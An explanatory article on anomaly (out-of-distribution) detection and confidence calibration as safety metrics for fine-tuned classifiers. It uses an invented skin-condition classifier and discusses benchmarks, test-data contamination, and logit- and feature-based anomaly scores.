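# Anomaly detection and confidence calibration as safety metrics for fine-tuned neural networks

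## Fine-tuned classifiers and the two ways their confidence can fail

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam" for emails. Developers commonly build one by taking a neural network trained on a large general dataset (*pre-training*) and training it further on data for one task (*fine-tuning*). Fine-tuning changes some or all of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. For each input, the classifier returns a class and a *confidence*, the probability it assigns to that class.

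People act on a classifier's confidence. A clinic might accept a diagnosis at 97% and call in a specialist at 60%. This is risky if the classifier is confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data, or if its confidence is higher than its accuracy. Anomaly detection is the attempt to catch the unfamiliar inputs, and calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Researchers score classifiers on both and often treat the scores as safety metrics.

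A classifier of skin photographs might have five classes: eczema, psoriasis, acne, common mole and melanoma. Its developers would start from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and fine-tune it on photographs from one clinic. This classifier and its figures are invented, but similar classifiers exist. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) describes a dataset with 26 conditions for a classifier to recognise and many others outside its classes, including impetigo, a contagious bacterial infection.

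### From photograph to confidence

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers that give the colour at each point. Successive layers turn the grid into a shorter list of numbers called *features*, which measure properties such as texture and edges. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 of them. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each of the five classes. These sums are the *logits*, raw scores that can take any value.

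The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and the sum runs over all the classes. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence. For one photograph the calculation might go like this:

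| Class | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 6.0 | 403.4 | 96.9% |
| Psoriasis | 2.0 | 7.4 | 1.8% |
| Acne | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
| Common mole | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4% |
| Melanoma | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2% |

The output is "eczema", with 97% confidence.

### What fine-tuning changes

The ImageNet network's last layer outputs 1,000 logits, many of them for dog breeds. The skin classifier's developers replace it with a new layer that outputs five. They then train the network on labelled skin photographs. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the probability of the correct classes.

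Developers choose which parameters to train. They can tune the whole network, which has about 25 million parameters in a ResNet-50. They can train only the new last layer, which has 10,245 parameters (2,048 weights and one constant for each class), and leave the pre-trained features unchanged. Or they can freeze the original network and train a small set of added parameters, an approach popular with large language models because it saves memory.

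Fine-tuning is usually short. In one set of experiments in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) trained networks without pre-training for 100 passes through the data and pre-trained ones for 10. They also found that accuracy depended on which parameters they tuned. They pre-trained and tuned a network on images altered to fool it, then tested it on altered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 57.4% correctly when they tuned the whole network and 46.6% when they tuned only the last layer.

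Whichever parameters the developers tune, the skin classifier still has five classes and no way to answer "none of these".

### A condition outside the list

A patient uploads a photograph of impetigo. The classifier returns eczema at 97%, with the logits in the table above.

Softmax forces the classifier to give some answer of this kind, because the five probabilities must add up to 1 and any probability taken from one known class must go to another. Softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit in the table leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{-10}$ cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The confidence is therefore still 97% with logits of −4, −8, −9, −9.5 and −10, even though these might well mean that the photograph resembles none of the five conditions and is merely less unlike eczema than the others.

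The exponential function makes this worse. With five equal logits, each class gets 20%, but raising one logit by 3 increases its class's share to 83%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many of neural networks' confident errors to this fast growth. In its experiments, a handwritten-digit classifier given random noise had an average confidence of 91%.

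An unfamiliar photograph sometimes produces nearly equal logits, and therefore low confidence, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence tended to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on correctly classified ones, even where it was high in absolute terms, so it can serve as a crude detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier trained to separate cats from dogs learns whatever features separate them. If an airplane happens to share some of those features, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence, although it looks like neither animal. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced heavily overlapping features for cats and dogs, since nothing in its training required it to tell them apart. The skin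 classifier has the same problem. Redness and crusting separate eczema from a mole well enough, but impetigo has both, so the classifier may label it eczema with high confidence.

Li and colleagues conclude from such cases that, in general, confidence measures how clearly one known label outscores the others, rather than the chance that the input belongs to any known class. Confidence can also be low when the input does belong to a known class. They found that ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply get unusually uncertain predictions, although these photographs come from the same source as the training data. A picture showing both acne and eczema could likewise get an uncertain prediction from the skin classifier, and a rule that treated low confidence as a sign of an unknown disease would wrongly flag it.

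### Confidence that runs ahead of accuracy

Confidence can also be wrong on ordinary photographs. Suppose the developers collect 1,000 new photographs from the same clinic, each showing one of the five conditions, on which the classifier is 95% confident. If that confidence were accurate, about 50 of the answers would be wrong, but the developers count 160. The classifier was right 84% of the time, and a doctor who relied on the 95% figure would have met more than three times as many errors as expected.

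When a *calibrated* classifier reports 95% confidence, it is right 95% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, give the example of a calibrated weather forecaster: it rains on 70% of the occasions when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong and can't show whether 95% was the correct confidence. Researchers therefore group many predictions by confidence and combine the gaps between confidence and accuracy into one number, the calibration error.

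Dermatology currently has this problem, at least with general-purpose models that rate their own confidence. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared models' confidence ratings, on a scale of one to five, with the opinions of three dermatologists per case. When the models gave their top rating, at least one dermatologist had listed the same diagnosis in 67% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 47% for GPT-4o-mini. The ratings also barely varied from case to case, so a clinic that referred only low-rated cases to a human would miss the ones the dermatologists found uncertain. These models were not fine-tuned classifiers and their ratings are not softmax probabilities, so the percentages are weak evidence of how far off the skin classifier's confidence would be.

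### Why test accuracy misses both

Developers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of right answers on photographs they held back from training. Those photographs come from the same clinic as the training photographs and carry the same five labels. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term "closed-world assumption" for the assumption that test data comes from the same distribution as training data. A test set built on that assumption contains no photographs of impetigo, so test accuracy doesn't measure how the classifier handles them.

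Overconfidence goes undetected for a different reason, because accuracy depends only on which logit is the largest. Doubling every logit leaves the predictions and the accuracy unchanged, but raises a confidence of 83% (one logit of 3, four of 0) to 99%. Two skin classifiers can therefore make the same mistakes on the same photographs while one has an average confidence of 84% and the other 95%. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika also report that pre-training can improve both calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs where it does little for accuracy.

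### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the same source as the task's training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different source. Only the task's own training data counts, so a photograph of a dog is OOD for a skin classifier even though the network's pre-training data included thousands of dogs. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* about CLIP, a network pre-trained on images paired with text. CLIP's training data is so broad that "different from the training data" no longer identifies the inputs people want to catch, so researchers who work with CLIP define OOD by the list of classes that the user supplies.

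The photograph of impetigo is an example of *semantic shift*, a change that brings in classes the classifier has no label for. *Covariate shift* changes how inputs look while the correct label stays the same. For example, the clinic might buy a new camera, or patients might start sending pictures taken in a dim bathroom, but eczema should still be labeled eczema. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent. For a vision system on the road that has no label for bicycles, the appearance of a bicycle is a semantic shift and nightfall is a covariate shift, and the two can occur together.

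Under semantic shift, a classifier should decline to answer because every available answer is wrong. Under covariate shift, such as a change of camera, the right answer is still available, and researchers disagree about what the classifier should do. Li and colleagues say that many users would rather have a classifier that copes with images from another hospital than one that merely flags them as different. Yang and colleagues accept this for most tasks, but for high-risk ones such as medical image classification, they would have the model reject anything that departs from its training distribution. For the skin classifier, the choice depends largely on whether it remains accurate on the new camera's pictures. If it does, rejecting them all would only add to the dermatologists' workload.

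Researchers disagree more about the terms "anomaly detection" and "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" than about the ideas behind them. In the strict usage of Yang and colleagues, anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group and looks for any semantic or covariate shift from it, while OOD detection mostly looks for new classes and must also classify familiar inputs correctly. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) instead uses "OOD detection" for semantic shift and "anomaly detection" for covariate shift. For Li and colleagues, an anomaly can be a rare example from the usual source, with no shift involved, such as psoriasis across a tattoo at the same clinic. Much of the work on classifiers ignores these distinctions. In *PixMix*, for instance, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) describe anomaly detection as estimating whether an input is OOD.

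### How both came to be safety metrics

The association with safety goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline paper, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits with the term "out-of-distribution detection". They worried about classifiers that fail without any outward sign, such as a medical model that keeps issuing confident diagnoses when it should pass difficult cases to a person. They described estimating when a model is in error as a great concern of AI safety.

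Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research roadmap, divided the field into four problems and put anomaly detection and calibration under "monitoring", which covers identifying hazards. Withstanding hazards falls under a separate problem, "robustness". According to the roadmap, an anomaly detector can warn the people in charge of a system about a hazard, provided it doesn't raise so many false alarms that they ignore it, and calibrated probabilities help them decide when to overrule the system.

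PixMix then reported calibration and anomaly detection in one table with three measures of robustness, and called all five "safety measures". The paper proposes a way to train image classifiers on pictures blended with fractals and similar patterns. Its comparison with older methods shows that calibration can improve while anomaly detection gets worse. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, an earlier method called Mixup cut the calibration error from 31.2% to 13.0%, but the chance that an anomalous image gets a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one fell from 77.7% to 71.7%. Anyone who had measured only calibration would have called Mixup a clear gain for safety. The fractal method improved both figures, to 8.1% and 89.3%.

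Dan Hendrycks is an author of the baseline, the roadmap and the PixMix paper, so the label owes a lot to him and his collaborators. He is also an author of the most direct check on it, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether supposed safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability and found that many do not. Whether calibration counts as a separate safety property depends on the formula. When Ren and colleagues measured it by the gap between confidence and accuracy, its correlation with accuracy was 15.2% across image classifiers and 20.1% across chat models, and they count anything under 40% as low. With the Brier score, another common measure, the correlation was above 95% for both. They left anomaly detection out of the study because, they said, it lacked well-established benchmarks.

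## Choosing the data to test on

Many of the problems with anomaly-detection benchmarks come from their data. A detector can look excellent or nearly useless depending on which unfamiliar images the tester picks and whether anyone has already used those images to build or adjust the detector.

### Splitting the data

The developers of the skin classifier need at least four sets of photographs:

| Set | For the skin classifier | Use |
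|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 8,000 photographs of the five conditions | Training the network |
| Held-out ID data | 1,000 more from the same clinic | Deciding when to stop training, fitting the temperature, setting the threshold |
| ID test set | Another 1,000 from the clinic | Measuring accuracy, calibration and false alarms |
| OOD test sets | Impetigo, ringworm, pictures with no skin in them | Measuring how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches |

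The temperature is a number that divides all the logits to correct overconfidence. The threshold is the anomaly score above which the system passes a photograph to a person. Developers who want to tune a detector, or choose among several, need a fifth set of OOD photographs so that they don't use the OOD test sets to make any choices. All the photographs of one patient should go into the same set, or the test will include skin that the network was trained on.

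Suppose the developers fit the temperature on the fine-tuning photographs instead. The network has adjusted its parameters to those photographs and may get 99% of them right, so a confidence of 95% is too low for them and the fit raises it. On new photographs, the classifier is right only 84% of the time.

Setting the threshold on the ID test set does less harm. A threshold chosen to accept 95% of 1,000 test photographs accepts 95% of them by construction, but the rate on fresh photographs from the same clinic would probably be within a point or two of that. The damage grows with the number of choices. Say the developers try 21 detectors on 150 OOD photographs, and every one of them really misses 20% of such photographs. Chance moves each measured rate by about 3 points, and if the 21 errors were independent, the best detector would appear to miss only about 14%. (Detectors tested on the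 same photographs tend to err together, so the real effect would be smaller.)

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that compares about 40 detection methods on common data, cites four earlier papers that chose detector settings on the test images themselves. It also corrects a fault in the benchmark's first version. Some methods train on a collection of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, and that collection shared classes with the OOD test sets, so a detector could learn to recognise the test classes. Version 1.5 removes this overlap. For ImageNet, it reserves 5,000 in-distribution (ID) photographs and 1,763 OOD images for tuning.

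OOD images used in training can resemble those used in testing even when the two sets share no classes. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of OOD images. Zhang and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100 and measured the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID input (guessing gives 50%). On the OOD test sets most like CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reached 88.3%, compared with 80.3% for plain confidence. On very different images it reached 81.4%, and several methods that used no OOD images in training did better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 88.3% result to the similarity between the OOD training images and one of the test sets.

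Li and colleagues saw something similar when they picked the combinations of features that best separated ImageNet from one OOD set. Detection improved on that set but got worse on two others, one of textures and one from the nature collection iNaturalist. Developers who tune on impetigo might likewise end up with a detector that is good at detecting impetigo but worse at detecting everything else, and they would find out only by testing on conditions they hadn't tuned on.

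### Near and far

*Near-OOD* inputs closely resemble the ID data, and *far-OOD* inputs clearly differ from it. For the skin classifier, a photograph of impetigo is near-OOD and a photograph of a car park is far-OOD. In OpenOOD v1.5, the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 contain photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far-OOD sets contain digits, textures and scenes.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues couldn't sort OOD sets by resemblance, so they called a set near if detectors did badly on it. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly by definition, but the split still affects how methods compare. The simplest detector uses the network's confidence as its score, called *maximum softmax probability* (MSP). On far-OOD sets, MSP had an AUROC of 85.2%, while ASH, a method that trims the network's features before scoring, had 95.7%. On near-OOD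 sets, MSP had 76.0% and ASH had 78.2%. Most of the OOD sets in earlier papers were far, so a reader of those papers would expect ASH to improve on MSP by much more than it does on near-OOD sets.

The clinic should favor test images that resemble what patients send. Photographs of the conditions its dermatologists diagnosed last year, excluding the five the classifier was trained to recognize, would make a better OOD test set than a public collection of textures. The developers should also include a few far-OOD sets, because patients will eventually upload images such as a black frame or a receipt. They should report results for each set separately, since an average over skin conditions and unrelated images mostly reflects how many unrelated images they included.

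### New classes or a new camera

OOD photographs often differ from ID photographs in more than their classes. If the clinic's impetigo pictures all come from another hospital's archive, the detector may flag them because of their lighting rather than the disease.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tested how much detectors rely on such cues. They collected photographs of classes that ImageNet lacks, taken the same way as ImageNet's own, and compared them with ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, paintings and other renderings of ImageNet classes. A detector of new classes should score the photographs as more anomalous than the renderings, but all nine detectors tended to do the reverse. MSP had an AUROC of 48.0%, and the other eight scored between 35.0% and 46.2%.

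They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised the bird with 98% confidence. ViM, a detector that combines features and logits, rated the original more familiar than 99% of the new-class photographs, but the zoomed version more familiar than only 61.6%. In another experiment, they ran detectors on networks with random parameters. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so the AUROC should be 50% whatever the images. It was about 50% for the new-class photographs, but the detectors flagged blurred pictures as anomalous and accepted noisy ones as normal.

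This sensitivity had inflated earlier results. On OpenImage-O, an OOD set from a different source than ImageNet, ViM beat MSP by 4.3 points of AUROC and a version of ASH beat it by 5.5. On the new-class photographs that resemble ImageNet's, ViM tied MSP, ASH did slightly worse, and no detector beat MSP by as much as one point. The clinic can avoid the problem by photographing impetigo with the same cameras and in the same rooms as eczema.

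### Full-spectrum testing

Real patients will also send unfamiliar-looking pictures of known conditions. *Full-spectrum* testing, which Zhang and colleagues added in OpenOOD v1.5, includes such pictures and counts them as ID. Their ID test set for ImageNet combines the ordinary test photographs with ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 (a second collection of photographs for the same classes) and 10,000 photographs from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The OOD sets stayed the same, so any fall in AUROC comes from the added ID images.

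The table compares MSP with GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, and SHE, which compares an image's features with those of training images. All figures are AUROC on ImageNet, in percent:

| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
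| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 90.9 | 83.0 |

Most of the methods lost more than 10 points on near-OOD sets. MOS, which sorts classes into broader groups, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best result from any combination of training and detector was 82.2% in the standard test and 69.7% in the full-spectrum one.

Zhang and colleagues count these losses as failures, because they want the classifier to answer under covariate shift. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%, so it would have misclassified nearly half of the images that the detector was supposed to accept. Some researchers therefore prefer *failure detection*, in which an input counts as ID only if the classifier gets it right. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also scored their nine detectors this way, and MSP came first in every comparison.

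Failure detection is the better test if a dermatologist reviews the images that the skin classifier flags, because the clinic wants it to flag a blurred photograph that it would have misclassified. If the developers instead use the flags to find new conditions to add to the classifier, a blurred photograph of eczema doesn't help them, and they should count it as ID.

### OOD sets that contain familiar objects

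A tester who takes an OOD set from a public collection also has to check that its images are OOD. ImageNet-O, an older set, has a class called "pastry dough", although ImageNet already has a class called "dough". Another benchmark treats "basin" as a new class, but many of its images look the same as photographs in ImageNet's "lakeside" class. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports such problems in most of the OOD sets then used for ImageNet. In some sets, more than half of the images contained an object from an ImageNet class.

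Contamination makes good detectors look bad. A common measure is FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. If a share $c$ of the supposed OOD images are really ordinary ID images, and the detector wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the genuine OOD ones, the measured value is about

$$0.95c + (1 - c)f.$$

If half of the set is contaminated, a perfect detector accepts 47.5% of it, and one that accepts 40% of genuine OOD images accepts 67.5%, so the measured difference between them is 20 points instead of 40.

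Bitterwolf and colleagues responded with NINCO, a set of 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes. They average scores over the classes; pooling all the images instead gives slightly different numbers, according to the documentation of the software library pytorch-ood. They also took 400 images from each of eleven older sets and removed those containing ImageNet objects. This left 383 of the plant photographs from iNaturalist, but only 172 images from Species and 153 from Places, a collection of scenes.

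*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) measured how the cleaning changes the scores of EVA02-L, a recent image network. Its average FPR95 on the eleven sets fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, and on Species it fell from 40.2% to 15.1%. The paper reports the best of 21 detectors for each set, which by chance makes results on the small cleaned samples look slightly better, but that can't explain the 25-point drop on Species.

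The photographs that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky assembled, also called ImageNet-OOD, went through a different kind of cleaning. They started from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection of about 21,000 classes to which ImageNet's 1,000 belong. Its classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific, so they could use the tree to remove whole groups:

- They removed every ImageNet class, along with everything above and below it in the tree. "Frozen dessert" went because it includes ice cream.
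- They removed all organisms, because WordNet's treatment of them is inconsistent. "Herbivore" contains photographs of cattle, but the tree doesn't connect the two.
- They removed classes that fit a broader version of a known class. A network that has learned to tell dogs from vehicles may in effect tell animals from vehicles, and then it's unclear whether a cat is new.

They then spent 20 hours picking classes that a person can tell apart from ImageNet's (a viola looks too much like a violin) and another six hours removing mislabelled images. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. Because of the second rule, the set contains no animals or plants, so it can't be used to test whether a detector would flag an unfamiliar species of bird.

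### OOD images from inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues object that even these two cleaned sets include images from outside the usual ImageNet test data, and that a detector might exploit some leftover difference in appearance. Their benchmark, Fi-ImageNet-1k (September 2026), takes its OOD images from ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 labelled photographs that usually serve as the ID test set. Some of those labels are wrong. One photograph labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish that has no ImageNet class.

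Two annotators separately examined each of the 2,597 photographs that an earlier relabelling project had been unable to place in any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they had a description by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, a list of classes often confused with it, and the classes that looked most similar to the photograph. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the photograph got a verdict only if all three then agreed.

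In the end, 655 photographs in 522 classes counted as OOD. Another 962 showed an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. The earlier project had marked 474 of the candidates as definitely outside ImageNet, but 197 of those contained an ImageNet object, so one round of human checking isn't enough to make a clean OOD set.

Detectors do very badly on these photographs. EVA02-L's best FPR95 was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The lowest value for any of the eight image classifiers was 64.4%. With 655 images, the standard error of such a figure is at most $1/(2\sqrt{655})$, or 1.95 percentage points, so the margin of error is less than 4 points either way, which is small compared with the gap between datasets. By the same formula, a clinic with 50 photographs of impetigo could have a margin as wide as 14 points either way.

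Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight networks that, like CLIP, match images to written class names. Such a network can also compare an image with names of things outside its class list. With lists of outside names that a developer could have compiled in advance, the lowest FPR95 was 51.2%. When they supplied the 522 correct names, the average fell to 13.8%. They present this figure as a lower bound rather than a detector's score, because the names come from the test set. The result suggests that these networks can distinguish the objects and that the difficulty is knowing which names to supply.

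Fi-ImageNet-1k is harder than most deployments would be because ImageNet's labellers got its images wrong, and more than half of the images show a close relative of the class on the label, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. It is also harder because ImageNet's training photographs went through the same kind of labelling and probably contain the same mistakes, so a network may have learned during training that a Denison barb is an electric ray. The 65% is therefore a poor forecast for the skin classifier, but the clinic could use the same method. It could search its own labelled photographs for cases of "eczema" that later turned out to be something else, remove them from the fine-tuning data, and use them as a near-OOD test set from its own cameras.

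### Classes the network met in pre-training

A network's pre-training data may include the classes chosen as unfamiliar, as the skin classifier's included dogs. If the network flags a photograph of a dog, we learn little about how it will treat something absent from all its training data.

Some networks have already learned the classes that ImageNet-OOD uses as unknowns. Its 637 classes were new to the networks that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested, which had trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But all 637 come from ImageNet-21K, and five of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had trained on ImageNet-21K's labels before fine-tuning.

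The table gives the best FPR95 from their 21 detectors for one such network, ConvNeXt-B. Beside it are ResNet-50, which trained on ImageNet alone, and DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without labels:

| OOD set | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 26.3% | 29.3% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 35.5% | 40.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 69.2% | 68.7% |

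Broad pre-training is associated with much better detection, but ConvNeXt-B's advantage over ResNet-50 is no larger on ImageNet-OOD, whose classes were certainly in its pre-training data, than on NINCO or OpenImage-O. DINOv2 gains nearly as much, even though its pre-training used no class names. This suggests that better features matter more than earlier training on the test classes. The evidence is weak because the networks also differ in size and design, and the other OOD sets may also share classes with the pre-training data.

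Having seen a class of anomaly during pre-training is a fair advantage if the deployed system will have it too. If patients sometimes upload pictures of their dogs, and the clinic will use this same pre-trained network, then a test with dogs measures what the clinic needs to know. The test is invalid if the dogs stand in for something that pre-training couldn't have covered, such as a disease that nobody has described yet. It's also invalid for comparing two detection methods that run on different networks, because the method whose network saw more relevant data in pre-training will get credit for that data. Test images that were themselves in the pre-training data are a worse problem than shared classes, since the network may have memorised them.

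To remove the overlap, a tester can delete from the OOD set every class that also appears in the pre-training data, using WordNet to catch broader and narrower names, and then look through the images for any overlap the names missed. Zhang and colleagues used WordNet in this way to keep CIFAR's classes out of their OOD training images, which meant removing 203 of 800 classes. The alternative is to delete the shared classes from the pre-training data and pre-train again, as Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika did in one of their checks. This preserves the OOD set but takes far more computation. Neither method is possible if the network's developers haven't published its pre-training data. The best substitute is to collect OOD photographs taken after the network's release. The network can't have memorised these images, but it may still have seen their classes.

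## Giving each input an anomaly score

An *anomaly score* is a number for each input that is higher when the input looks more out-of-distribution. (Many papers reverse the sign and give familiar inputs the higher number.)

Most detectors compute the score from the classifier's logits or features. Some newer ones compare an image with written class names, or compare a fine-tuned language model with the model it started from.

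### Scores from the logits

As an anomaly score, MSP is the confidence with its sign reversed:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k$$

The classifier computes these probabilities anyway, so MSP adds almost no computation and needs no training data at test time. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried it on text and speech as well as images. One of their networks labelled the words in *Wall Street Journal* articles as nouns, verbs and so on. When they used MSP to tell those words from words in tweets, the AUROC was 80%. For words from blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, it was only 61%, and the network's average confidence on the blog words was 93%.

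MSP also has trouble when several known classes look alike. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and a network may recognise a dog easily but split its probability among four of them. The low confidence then makes an ordinary photograph look anomalous. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit instead:

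$$s_{\text{max logit}}(x) = -\max_k z_k$$

Suppose the skin classifier gives a photograph of both eczema and acne a logit of 6 for each of those classes and 0 for the other three. Softmax gives eczema and acne just under 50% each, so the photograph is far more anomalous by MSP than one that gets eczema at 97%. But the largest logit can be 6 for both photographs, in which case they get the same maximum-logit score.

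Hendrycks and colleagues tested the idea on a network trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The average AUROC over five OOD sets rose from 76.0% with MSP to 85.8% with the maximum logit. Most of that gain came from artificial images. The AUROC rose from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of scenes that the network had no labels for. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart, the two scores performed almost equally well.

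The maximum logit has another advantage for classifiers that can give an input several labels at once. These classifiers compute a separate probability for each label, and the probabilities needn't add up to 1, so MSP doesn't naturally apply. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax to such a classifier to use MSP, the AUROC fell by 19.6%.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all of the logits:

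$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The name comes from physics, where higher-energy states are less likely. The sum is the denominator of the softmax, so this score is also nearly free. Here is how it treats two inputs to a classifier with three classes:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 1, 0 | 1.5, −1.5, −2.5 |
| Exponentials | 54.60, 2.72, 1.00 | 4.48, 0.22, 0.08 |
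| Sum of exponentials | 58.32 | 4.79 |
| Confidence | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Log of the sum | 4.07 | 1.57 |
| Energy | −4.07 | −1.57 |

B's logits are A's logits minus 2.5. This shift doesn't change the softmax output, so MSP is the same for both inputs, while energy and the maximum logit both score B as more anomalous by 2.5. These two scores tend to agree because the log of the sum in the energy score exceeds the largest logit by at most $\log K$ for $K$ classes, or 1.6 for the skin classifier. They differ most when several logits are high. The log of the sum is 6.70 for the photograph of both eczema and acne and 6.03 for the photograph classified as eczema with 97% confidence, so the photograph with two conditions is less anomalous by energy.

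Liu and colleagues explain MSP's weakness by taking its logarithm:

$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so subtracting them discards much of the information. They illustrate this with a photograph from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number, for which the network's confidence was 1.0 and 0.99 and the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. However, a detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, and MSP also ranked these two correctly, so the example is weaker than it looks.

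Their averages are better evidence. On six OOD sets for CIFAR-10, energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC on textures fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Energy was better at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, but hardly better over all thresholds.

The overall level of the logits may not carry any information, because training minimises $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and this depends only on the differences between logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ID and OOD inputs often have a similar average logit, but ID inputs tend to have a higher maximum and lower values elsewhere. Pairs like A and B, whose logits differ only in overall level, may therefore be uncommon in practice. The paper's score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the largest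 logit and each of the others. It is 3.5 for both A and B, so it can't separate them either.

### Scores from the features

The *Mahalanobis* score measures how far an input's features are from those of the nearest known class. To set it up, the developers run the 8,000 fine-tuning photographs through the network, record the 2,048 features of each, and average them within each class. They also compute a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how the features vary together. If a new photograph has features $f$ and the class means are $\mu_c$, its score is

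$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)$$

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training photographs vary little. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a photograph that differs from the class mean by 2 units in only the first feature scores $2^2/4 = 1$, while the same difference in only the second scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$.

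At test time, the detector needs the five class means and the matrix, which has about 4.2 million entries, but not the photographs. The original version, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), takes more computation. It measures the distance at every layer, and at each one it first alters the input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, which requires computing a gradient. It then combines the distances from all the layers using weights that must be fitted. Zhang and colleagues list this paper among those whose settings were chosen using the test images.

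A few odd training photographs can distort the covariance matrix. If mislabelled pictures raise the variance of the second feature from 0.25 to 1, the same 2-unit deviation scores 4 instead of 16, and an unfamiliar disease that differs in that feature becomes harder to detect. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, adjust the matrix separately for each new input. They reduce the variance in the direction of the input's features, which increases distances along it. They limit the change to directions in which the training data varies least, to preserve the main differences between classes. They report better results than earlier methods in most of their tests on CIFAR and ImageNet.

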